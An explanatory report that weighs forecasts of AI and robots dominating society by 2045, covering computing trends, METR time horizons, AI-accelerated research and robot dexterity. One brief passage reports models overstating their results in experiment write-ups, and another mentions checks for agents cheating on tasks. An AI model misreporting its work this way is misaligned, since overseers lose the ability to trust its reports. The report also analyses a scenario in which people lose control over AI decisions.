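# Could AI and robots dominate society by 2045?

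## What the question means and how a forecast to 2045 is made

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks that otherwise need human thought, such as translating a letter or writing a program. A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Computer scientists have suggested since the 1950s that machines might one day do any work a person can do, and two well-known forecasts put the date at 2045. Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and writer, gave that year for the "singularity", a change too fast for unaided human minds to follow. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University in Texas, later used the same year for a narrower claim about jobs.

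### Where the date comes from

Kurzweil's argument starts from the price of computing. *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) plots how much computing speed $1,000 bought in 49 calculators and computers of the twentieth century. That speed doubled every three years before 1950, every two years from then until 1966, and every year by 2001. Moore's law, the observation that engineers fit twice as many transistors on a chip about every two years, covers only the latest part of this record. Electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and single transistors came earlier, and whenever one method neared its limit, another replaced it. Kurzweil argues that progress speeds up because engineers use each generation of tools to design the next.

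Kurzweil used this trend to predict a date in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), and the research group AI Impacts reconstructed his calculation in *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015). One brain does the equivalent of roughly 10¹⁶ calculations per second, and all living people together do about 10²⁶. In the early 2030s, $1,000 should buy 10¹⁷ calculations per second. If the world then spends $10¹² a year on computers, a billion times $1,000, each year's new machines will add 10⁹ × 10¹⁷ = 10²⁶ calculations per second, equal to all living human brains combined. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 should buy that same 10²⁶, and a year's production at the same spending would equal a billion times the combined capacity of all human brains.

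The threshold is hard to defend. As AI Impacts pointed out, it is unclear why adding one humanity's worth of computing a year would leave the 2030s fairly calm while adding a billion times as much would transform the 2040s. The calculation also covers only hardware. Kurzweil accepted that machines would need the right software too, which he expected to come from studying the brain.

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes thirty doublings, and completing them between the early 2030s and 2045 would require one every five or six months. Kurzweil expected each doubling to keep getting faster, as it had through the twentieth century, but later figures show it taking longer. His book *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) put the doubling time at about sixteen months and reported that a dollar bought 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, whereas doubling every year for those eighteen years would have given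 about 260,000 times as much. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, found that the average dollar spent on AI chips between 2023 and 2025 bought 49% more performance each year, a doubling every 1.7 years. The two measures count different things, but at 1.7 years each, thirty doublings would take 51 years, delaying the billionfold increase until the 2080s.

Kurzweil nonetheless kept 2045, now describing it as the time by which people will have extended their minds "many millions-fold" by connecting their brains to computers. In this forecast, AI becomes part of people and does not compete with them. The slower growth in hardware weakens his separate forecast, that a computer would pass for a person in written conversation by 2029, much less, because that required about as much computing as one brain, not a billion times as much as all human brains combined.

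Vardi's claim has no such calculation behind it. In *The Consequences of Machine Intelligence*, an article for *The Atlantic*, Vardi (2012) mentioned Kurzweil's date, remarked that believers in the singularity were outside the mainstream, and then predicted that by 2045 machines would be capable of "a very significant fraction" of human work, and perhaps all of it. Because Vardi already knew Kurzweil's date, the match between the two forecasts is not independent support for either.

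By 2016 the wording had become stronger. Rice University announced a talk by Vardi to the American Association for the Advancement of Science in a release titled *When machines can do any job, what will humans do?* (2016). The release said machines would be capable of "almost any job" within thirty years, and asked whether the world economy could adapt to unemployment above 50%. Both versions concern what machines will be *able* to do. The unemployment figure was part of a question, and Vardi had reasons to treat it as one. *Humans, machines, and the future of work* (Vardi, 2016), an article adapted from a 2015 talk at Oxford, argued that societies took at least 200 years to adapt fully to the industrial revolution.

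### Four senses of "dominated"

Kurzweil and Vardi were forecasting different things, and neither was quite forecasting a society that machines dominate. The word has at least four meanings that a forecaster could test:

- **Dominance by presence**: robots and automated devices are a visible part of most places and activities, measured for example in robots per person.
- **Dominance by dependence**: food, power, transport, money and health care would fail quickly if automated systems stopped.
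- **Dominance in work**: machines do more than half of the paid tasks, mental and physical, that people did in the mid-2020s.
- **Dominance in control**: AI systems make most consequential decisions and people can no longer readily reverse them.

A country has gone a long way towards dominance by dependence if its power grid would fail within minutes of its control software stopping, and payment terminals and filling station pumps would fail soon after. Such a country may have hardly any robots, and its engineers still decide what the software is for. Dependence is the easiest of the four conditions to meet without anyone noticing. Kurzweil thought in 2005 that modern civilisation would already stop functioning if all the world's intelligent software failed.

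A factory with no workers can still have a human owner, who can close it, sell it or have it make something else. If most workplaces were like this, the society would meet the test for dominance in work, but the owners would still be in control. Such a society would not necessarily have mass unemployment, because the definition covers only tasks that people did in the mid-2020s, and by 2045 people might earn their living from tasks that nobody yet pays for. Vardi doubted this, citing a finding that in 2010 only 0.5% of American workers were in industries that had not existed in 2000.

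A government that always follows AI advice is the hardest of these cases. Ministers sign every order, so formally they decide everything. Whether the country meets the test for control depends on what happens when a minister wants to refuse. If the ministry has staff who can check the advice and draw up another budget, people can still reverse the decision, and constant agreement may only mean that the advice is good. But if after fifteen years nobody there can prepare a budget without AI, the right to refuse has lost most of its value, and the country could reach dominance in control even with no robots on its streets.

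This report also distinguishes between possible, plausible and likely outcomes. An outcome is *possible* if nothing known rules it out, which is a very weak claim. It is *plausible* if its probability is at least about one in ten, and *likely* if its probability is more than one in two. A plausible outcome can therefore have less than an even chance of happening. It can still deserve preparation, since people insure their houses against fires that are far less probable than one in ten.

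### Extending a trend

Most forecasts to 2045 begin with extrapolation: measure how fast something has grown, assume a rule for its growth, and carry the rule forward. The simplest rule is exponential growth, in which a quantity rises by the same proportion every year:

N(t) = N₀(1 + g)^t

A quantity that starts at N₀ and grows at a yearly rate g reaches N₀(1 + g)^t after t years. It doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years, where ln is the natural logarithm. Growth of 10% a year doubles a quantity in 7.3 years and multiplies it by 6 over the nineteen years from 2026 to 2045. Over the same period, growth of 20% a year multiplies it by 32, and growth of 30% by 146.

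Small differences in the growth rate g produce large differences in the forecast for 2045. Epoch AI estimated that computing per dollar grows by 49% a year, with a range of 36% to 66%. Over nineteen years, growth of 49% a year multiplies computing per dollar by about 1,950, while the two ends of the range give about 345 and 15,000. The choice of years to measure matters even more. The same series grew by only 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. The first rate would give a threefold gain over nineteen years, and the second a gain of about 500,000 times.

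Nothing grows exponentially for ever, because buyers, materials or room run out. The usual formula for growth that meets a limit is the logistic curve, or S-curve:

N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

K is the ceiling, r sets how steep the curve is, e is the constant 2.718..., and t₀ is the inflection point, when the quantity reaches half of K and growth stops speeding up. Long before t₀, the "1 +" in the denominator hardly matters, so the formula is almost exactly exponential, with a growth factor of e^r a year.

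In this invented example, a country has 1,000 delivery robots in 2026, and the number is growing by about 40% a year. The table compares unlimited growth with two S-curves that start from the same number but have ceilings of 500,000 and 50,000 robots.

| Year | Exponential | S-curve, ceiling 500,000 | S-curve, ceiling 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2027 | 1,400 | 1,399 | 1,389 |
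| 2028 | 1,960 | 1,956 | 1,923 |
| 2029 | 2,744 | 2,734 | 2,652 |
| 2036 | 28,925 | 27,395 | 18,560 |
| 2045 | 597,630 | 272,485 | 46,211 |

After three years the highest and lowest figures differ by about 3%, which is less than the error in many real counts. By 2045 the highest is thirteen times the lowest. More careful counting in the early years would not help much, because the ceiling, K, barely affects the early figures. A forecaster has to estimate K from other evidence, such as the number of parcels people order or what a human courier costs.

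A dispute over AI itself shows the same difficulty in real data. METR, a research organisation in Berkeley, California, rates AI systems by their time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for a software task that the system has a 50% chance of completing. METR found that this figure was growing exponentially. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's results up to November 2025 and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. Their curve passed much closer to the points than METR's did, but the comparison favoured it because they had chosen the curve to minimise the error they reported, while METR had fitted its line to logarithms. They concluded that the data alone could not rule out either an exponential or an S-curve.

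Later results favour METR so far. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the measurements up to May 2026. They criticised the time-horizon measure because a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, but they did not dispute the exponential growth they saw. This is evidence against an inflection in mid-2025, but a later one is still possible.

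Ge and colleagues also proved that if several technologies each follow an S-curve and their effects multiply, the combined curve keeps climbing steeply while new technologies replace old ones, then levels off after the last one passes its inflection point. So Kurzweil can be right that every past computing method gave way to a better one, and the trend can still end, because a curve fitted to past data cannot show whether another invention will follow. The long record of replacements is a reason to expect another, but how strong a reason is a matter of judgement, and much of the disagreement about 2045 is over that judgement.

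### The links between a trend and a dominated society

Even a correct extrapolation answers only the question its data measured. A forecast of a machine-dominated society has to pass through up to five links:

1. Ability: machines can do the task, reliably enough to be useful.
2. Production: factories build enough of the machines, and enough chips and power stations to run them.
3. Adoption: firms, households and governments put the machines to use.
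4. Feedback: automated industry speeds up its own growth, for instance by building more robots with robots.
5. Control: decisions pass to the machines, and people lose the means to take them back.

A trend in one step toward AI dominance does not prove anything about the next step. A program that can plan a kitchen cannot install the cupboards. Anyone can copy the program in seconds, but someone has to build each robot. Production also runs ahead of use, and Epoch AI warned that its figures count chips that have been sold, some of which are not yet running. Even if a factory can build other factories, a person may still own it and be able to shut it down.

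Decades of exponential growth in computing had done very little to speed up affordable parcel delivery when the economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book in 2005. In that review, which he republished in October 2026 in *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) noted that his copy took six weeks to arrive from the United States, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time. Anyone with an internet connection could download shelves of books in minutes. Kurzweil replies to this kind of objection that sufficiently advanced technology will make the old limits irrelevant, but that is a second forecast and needs its own evidence.

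We should also be less confident in the whole chain than in any single link. Suppose dominance in work needs the first three links, and each has a 60% chance if the ones before it hold. Each link is then likely, but the chance that all three hold is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 22%, which makes the outcome plausible but not likely. If an outcome needed all five links at the same odds, its chance would be about 8%, just short of plausible. The four senses of dominance do not all need the same links. Simple robots that are good at only one thing can fill the streets, and AI systems could take over a government's decisions even if no factory built a robot.

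## Machine learning: how far the trend in mental work reaches

Ability is the first of the five links, and most of the recent progress in it comes from machine learning. In this method, a training program adjusts billions of numbers inside a model until the model's output fits a large collection of examples, so programmers don't have to write out the rules for a task. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text in this way.

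### Where the gains came from

Companies have trained each generation of models with more computing power, and researchers have found algorithms that use it more efficiently. "Effective compute" combines the two gains by measuring how much developers would have had to scale up an older method to match a newer model. In an example from METR's 2025 survey of forecasters, a new model uses twice the computing power and its algorithms need half as much for the same result, so effective compute rises fourfold.

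A third gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and the training program strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This works best where a computer can check the answers, for example by running tests on code or verifying a formal proof line by line. The choice of a research direction can be checked only years later, if at all. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) named coding and mathematics as the two fields that gained from this training.

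Developers also turned models into agents by running them inside software that lets them issue commands, read the results and choose their next step, for hours if necessary. In June 2026 OpenAI's agents still worked fewer hours than its researchers. Later that year the agents worked 3.1 workdays for every eight hours of human labour, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*.

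### How METR measures the length of a task

METR's time horizon expresses the combined effect of these gains in hours of human work. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays professionals with about five years' experience on average to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. Each AI agent then makes six attempts at every task, and staff look for runs in which it cheated. Finally METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

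p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the chance that the agent succeeds at a task that takes a person t hours, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon, the shorter task length at which p is 0.8, is h × 0.25^(1/β).

A two-hour horizon means that an agent succeeds at about half of the tasks that take people two hours, though it usually finishes several times faster than they do. Its chance of success varies widely from task to task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

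*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents METR's newest measurements, which include much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report in The Information that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this horizon doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. Growth has become faster, as *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

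Forecasters who expected the older pace have been too cautious. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours, a full working week. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) thought this forecast was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours.

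The growth rate is more certain than any single horizon. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. In its January 2026 task set, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours, and it estimated the human times for the rest. A pseudonymous analyst carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026). The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That factor equals 1.2 doublings, so it would move a forecast by about five months if the doubling time is four months, or fourteen months if it is twelve.

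### From three hours to a work-year

In May 2026 a model reached a horizon of about 3.1 hours at 80% success. A work-year is about 2,000 hours, or 645 times as long, so the horizon would have to double 9.3 more times (log₂ 645) to reach one work-year.

An employer who wanted to leave the work unchecked would need a success rate above 80%. METR has not measured a 99% horizon, which would require many more very short tasks, but its curve gives a rough estimate. If the 50% horizon is five times the 80% horizon, the curve's slope, β, is about 0.86, and the 99% horizon is four or five minutes, about 41 times shorter than the 80% horizon. Reaching a work-year at 99% would then take 5.4 more doublings than reaching it at 80%.

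| Doubling time | Work-year at 80% success | Work-year at 99% success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | about 3 years (2029) | about 5 years (2031) |
| 7 months | about 5.5 years (2031) | about 8.5 years (late 2034) |
| 12 months | about 9 years (2035) | about 15 years (2041) |

The 80% horizon would still be below a work-year at the start of 2045 only if its doubling time averaged more than two years until then, over six times what it is now. Nguyen and Fithian found that the horizon was easier to extend below 30 minutes, which may have made the past trend look too fast. But the leading models passed 30 minutes well before 2026, and the doubling time has shortened since.

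If anything like this trend holds, task length will stop being the obstacle long before 2045. But METR's tasks are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. A person can start on them with no knowledge of the project, as a new contractor would. METR warns that most jobs are different, and that its agents did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the whole result. The forecast therefore depends on how far success on checkable tasks carries over to other work.

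### Mathematics, where a computer can check the answer

AI's results in mathematics during the autumn of 2026 went far beyond test questions. On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about fluid flow with a million-dollar prize. About 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours, according to *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026). That is up to 880,000 agent-hours, or 440 work-years, but METR would not count it as one long task because many agents can share the work.

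In October OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026), so the model solved or made progress on roughly one in eleven. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. About 45% of the manuscripts came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026). Standard tests now leave little room to measure further improvement. Latent Space reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest version of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

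After this, it is hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people already know. But mathematics is the field best suited to training by reward. An agent can try thousands of wrong arguments with little harm if a proof checker rejects them, while a manager choosing between two business plans has no comparable check.

### Research and other work that needs judgement

METR included some tasks of this second kind in its November update. It asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its researchers considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

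The most detailed figures on real work come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimates how often agents completed the company's own researchers' tasks without human help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23% in March. For tasks that would take four to eight hours, the rate was 35%, compared with 13% in March. *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. In September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that people had intervened in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

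The writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures discredit the popular extrapolations. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculated that at 80% success, horizons based on METR's measure are 33 times as long as the horizon inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. A factor of 33 is only five doublings, or about three years at the pace of 2019 to 2025. The delay would be modest if both horizons grew at the same rate, but Naam also found that the horizon inside OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October.

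OpenAI's percentages allow a rough check. Treat the two bands as tasks of three and six hours, put METR's curve through the two success rates for each month, and extend the resulting growth to 2,000 hours:

| Threshold | Horizon, March 2026 | Horizon, October 2026 | Doubling time | Reaches a work-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% success | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 5 months | 2030 |
| 80% success | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 19 months | 2046 |

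The same four percentages give dates sixteen years apart. Agents got much better at long tasks, but the curve also became flatter, so they are nearly as likely as before to fail at short ones. The 80% row is less certain because it extrapolates to tasks far shorter than two hours, the shortest length in these data. Researchers may also have given agents harder work as the agents improved, which would hide part of the progress. Still, the 80% row supports Naam's point, and reliability matters most to anyone who wants to stop supervising agents.

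Epoch AI ran two tests that used its own staff's work and field as the standard. In one, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real Epoch tasks and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of an employee on any task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% against that standard and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%. The two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, so the index was a poor guide to this kind of work. The models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings.

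Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) describes the other test, in which two models tried to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method.

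Results on freelance work are more encouraging about how fast such gaps can close. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators judge whether a paying client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects when the index began, and Claude Fable 5 later met it on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. It still failed on most projects, but the success rate had risen sixfold without an automatic test to train against.

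On balance, the evidence suggests a delay rather than a fixed barrier. Scores have risen on both measures of real work that have been repeated, OpenAI's tasks and the freelance projects. METR also found similar exponential trends in fields outside software, though they started from very different levels. The worst results are for invention and judgement, which researchers have measured too few times to estimate a doubling time.

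### Whether AI research speeds itself up

All these extrapolations assume a steady pace, but progress could speed up if AI does AI research, because better models would help build their successors sooner. Anthropic gave METR unusual access to internal data on this question for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times, on an internal index that combines many benchmarks. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

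Doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than doubling researchers' output, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Effective compute grows at a rate s + c, where s comes from better software and c from more computing power. If c stays the same, software growth must rise from s to 2s + c to double the total rate. This is three times its old rate if s and c started equal, and 2.5 times if s was twice c.

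Researchers also need computers for their experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so making software progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as people use up the easy ones, so Cotra settles on about ten times as much. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times. The match between these figures is weaker evidence than it looks, because Cotra's estimate depends largely on the assumed importance of experiments. If labour counted for a third of output instead of half, the same gain in software progress would take 8 to 27 times as much labour.

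Whether AI progress speeds itself up depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes a year. If each further doubling takes 80% as long as the one before, ten doublings take four and a half years. If each takes 25% longer, ten take 33 years. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop into three steps: better models supply more research labour, labour adds to total research effort, and effort produces better models. Davidson now thinks the first step is much stronger than he did before. He changed his mind only slightly about the second, because a shortage of computing power for experiments could still become a constraint later.

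The published evidence for acceleration is thin. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that data from the public models alone would also fit a single jump followed by a return to the old pace. Only the data from unreleased models make the faster trend clear. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, a recent Anthropic model, could fully automate AI research.

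Several things could slow progress. If agents did 80% of research instantly and people still had to do the other 20%, research would go at most five times as fast. The early gains from training by reward may also be hard to repeat. A company that uses 1% of its computing power for this training can easily raise that share tenfold, but one that already uses half cannot. For this reason *METR Time Horizons*, an article on METR's January update, predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. By November 2026 the slowdown had not appeared. Data may also run short, because the supply of human-written text is limited and models can generate useful practice material for themselves mainly where the answers can be checked.

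Money is a firmer limit. A budget of $1 billion that doubled every year would pass $500 trillion by 2045, several times the world's yearly output, so companies cannot keep scaling by spending more. Suppose spending levelled off now, algorithms stopped improving, and only the 49% yearly gain in computing per dollar that Epoch AI measured continued. If each doubling of computing power still doubled the time horizon, which nobody has tested at such lengths, METR's 80% horizon would reach a work-year in about 2042. The much shorter 80% horizon estimated from OpenAI's own research tasks would reach it in about 2048. Even under these pessimistic assumptions, one date falls before 2045 and the other only three years after. By 2045, therefore, AI systems will likely be able to do most of the mental work people did at computers in the mid-2020s.

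## Robot skill: why physical work is harder to automate

Employers pay people for physical work such as lifting, fitting, cleaning, cooking and nursing, so AI systems that could do all desk work would still leave much of the economy to people. To dominate work, AI and robots would have to do both kinds of task, and recent progress on them has been uneven. In a November 2026 test, GPT-6.2 Astra steered a simulated humanoid robot through ten sums on an abacus without a failure, but no model got any laundry into a washing machine.

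Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described what is now called Moravec's paradox in the 1980s. Ma's *Transforming the Future of AI and Robotics with Multimodal LLMs* defines it as the finding that high-level reasoning takes a computer little calculation, while basic sensing and movement take a great deal. Moravec attributed this to evolution. Animals have been getting better at seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and people do both so easily that they don't notice how hard the problem is. Abstract reasoning evolved more recently, and people notice the effort it takes.

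Moravec's paradox summarises what engineers had managed at the time and is not a law. Physical work may also be harder to automate because machines have fewer records of it to learn from. Language models learned from the reasoning people wrote down in books and on websites, but almost nobody wrote down physical details such as how hard to squeeze a wet plate.

### How a robot turns a request into a movement

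Suppose someone asks a humanoid to put a watering can into the green bin on the bottom shelf, a request that Parada (2026) describes in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*. A modern robot handles it in a loop:

1. Cameras take pictures of the room, and a sensor in each joint measures its angle. Some hands also have touch sensors.
2. A planning model breaks the request into steps, such as walking to the table and picking up the can.
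3. A second model takes in the latest pictures, the joint readings and the current step, and puts out the next movement.
4. A fast control program works out how far each joint must turn to make that movement, and sends commands to the motors.
5. The cameras take new pictures, and the loop starts again. The planning model checks whether the step has worked and repeats it if not.

Roboticists call the model in step 3 a policy, which can be written as a = π(I, q, ℓ), where I is the images, q the joint and touch readings, ℓ the instruction in words, and a the action, such as a new position and rotation for the gripper. A vision-language-action model is a policy built from a language model that can also process images. Google researchers built the first, RT-2, by training such a model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations (Williams, *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, 2026).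 The largest version needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. At one command a second, a robot could miss a cup's entire fall from a table to the floor, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Newer policies usually produce a short sequence of movements at once, and the control program carries it out while the policy computes the next.

Feedback matters as much as the choice of movement. RoboColiseum, a set of simulated robot tests, includes trials in which researchers removed one part of the feedback loop at a time. When robots weren't told how far each movement had missed its target, success fell from 90% to 80% and the average run grew from 32.5 to 58 minutes, according to a Chinese news report, 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4*. A robot with no record of its earlier moves picked up a block, then kept trying the same failed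 way of putting it down.

Since September 2026 engineers have also tried general language models in place of the specialised policy. GPT-6 Astra can give the exact positions a gripper should move to, but Williams found that it paused for seconds between movements. When someone had it control a four-legged robot's walking directly, at 50 commands a second, the attempt lasted five seconds, according to 虎嗅网's *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Researchers at Anthropic found that language models mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, and did much better when they supervised an already trained controller. This division of labour may last a while, because a robot also needs a small model on board in case its internet connection drops.

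### Where the training data comes from

The most direct way to teach a robot is teleoperation, in which a person steers it through a task with a headset, joysticks or a wearable frame. Someone repeats the task hundreds of times, and engineers train a model on the recordings. The recordings provide exactly the data the model needs, images paired with the right movements. But an hour of data takes at least an hour of someone's time to collect, and the operator often can't feel what the robot is touching.

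Training robots in simulation is far cheaper than training physical ones, since thousands of virtual robots can practise at once and break nothing. It works well for balance and walking. *Simulation and Human Mocap* describes HOVER, a whole-body controller for humanoid robots. NVIDIA researchers and their collaborators trained it in simulation, and it then worked on real robots with no further training. Simulators are worse at modelling cloth, liquids and the friction between a finger and a plate, so a robot can learn a grip that fails on real plates.

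Video of people is the most plentiful source of training data for robots, and it covers nearly everything people do with their hands. But it doesn't show the forces involved or the commands that would make a robot's differently shaped hand do the same thing.

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in 2025 that the data available to train robots falls far short of the text used to train language models. He estimated that a person would need about 100,000 years to read the text used to train one language model. At 250 words a minute without a break, that is about 13 trillion words. RT-2's 130,000 demonstrations, at an assumed 30 seconds each, would take about 45 days to watch nonstop. Companies have recorded much more since then, but robots still have no source of training data comparable to the internet. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty,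 Robson and colleagues, 2026) also raises this problem.

Goldberg proposed using conventional engineering to get robots doing useful jobs first, so that they collect data as they work. A fleet of 100,000 robots working round the clock would record 100,000 robot-years of data in a year. Much of that data would be repetitive, though, and a year of sorting the same brackets would do little to help a robot learn to handle laundry.

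Developers of general robot models reply that robots don't need to close the whole gap, because a policy made from a language model already contains knowledge of what a dishwasher is and where plates go. Their recent results support this. Google DeepMind (2025) trained its first Gemini Robotics model mainly on recordings from one type of two-armed robot. By July 2026, according to Parada, the company could adapt a successor to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. 虎嗅网 also reports that a Carnegie Mellon researcher recorded a person doing a new task and gave the video to GPT-6 Astra, which then used a robot arm to do the same task on the first attempt.

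Better language models also make the other sources easier to use. An engineer gave GPT-6 Astra recordings of a real robot, and the model rebuilt the scene as a working simulation, including the physical properties of the objects. Progress in automating mental work therefore helps automate physical work, although a model's simulation can still get the friction wrong.

### Touch and hands

Rodney Brooks spent decades at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, he argues that today's humanoids will not become skilful with their hands, however much investors spend on training them. His main reason is touch. The human hand has about 17,000 receptors for light touch alone (Fortune, 2025), and people use them constantly to tell whether a grip is slipping. Recordings that leave out touch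 cannot teach a robot to respond to it, so Brooks doubts that more data of the present kind will help.

But some physical tasks have proved easier for robots than one roboticist expected. He designed a set of tests meant to be too hard for current robots, and he thought turning a key or spreading peanut butter would need force sensors. Then he visited Physical Intelligence, a company that makes general robot models, and learned that its robots had done both with cameras alone, after the company simply trained its models on more demonstrations. "It turns out I wildly underestimated what's possible", he said in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*.

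That result disproves the strong claim that contact tasks always need touch, but it says little about tasks where the camera can't see the contact, such as finding a coin in a pocket. It also doesn't show that a humanlike hand is the right tool. Google DeepMind's results for Gemini Robotics 2, which Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* collected, differ widely between a five-fingered hand and a simple two-fingered gripper:

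| Device | Task | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Five-fingered hand | Unscrewing a light bulb | 92% |
| Five-fingered hand | Tying a rubbish bag | 44% |
| Five-fingered hand | Ziplock bag | 40% |
| Five-fingered hand | Screwing in a light bulb | 36% |
| Five-fingered hand | Using a dustpan | 32% |
| Two-fingered gripper | Precise insertion | 90% |
| Two-fingered gripper | Sorting varied tools into kits | 79% |
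| Two-fingered gripper | General picking and placing | 74% |

The two devices did different tasks, so their results can't be compared fairly. Still, the two light-bulb rows fit Brooks's argument well. Removing a bulb takes little more than turning it, but putting one in requires finding the thread, which people do mostly by feel.

Brooks is less pessimistic about robots in general than about robot hands. He expects plenty of humanoid robots by about 2040, but thinks they will look like neither today's models nor people. Their shape makes no difference to whether robots dominate work. Dishwashers, for example, replaced a great deal of hand washing without copying the human hand.

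### What current robots can do

Parada (2026) introduced *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, a newer Google DeepMind model, on 10 November. The best recent workplace result comes from a trial at Mercedes-Benz car plants in Hungary and Germany, where humanoids running Google DeepMind models picked loose metal brackets and packed them into containers for the production line. They succeeded 96% of the time, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

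*DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, pointed out that DeepMind did not say how many attempts the robots made, how long each took or how fast the line ran. The number of attempts matters because a robot that succeeds 24 times out of 25 also scores 96%, but its true success rate could be as low as about 80%. The trial was a proof of concept with one kind of part, so it is good evidence that humanoids can do a narrow factory job but weak evidence about anything else.

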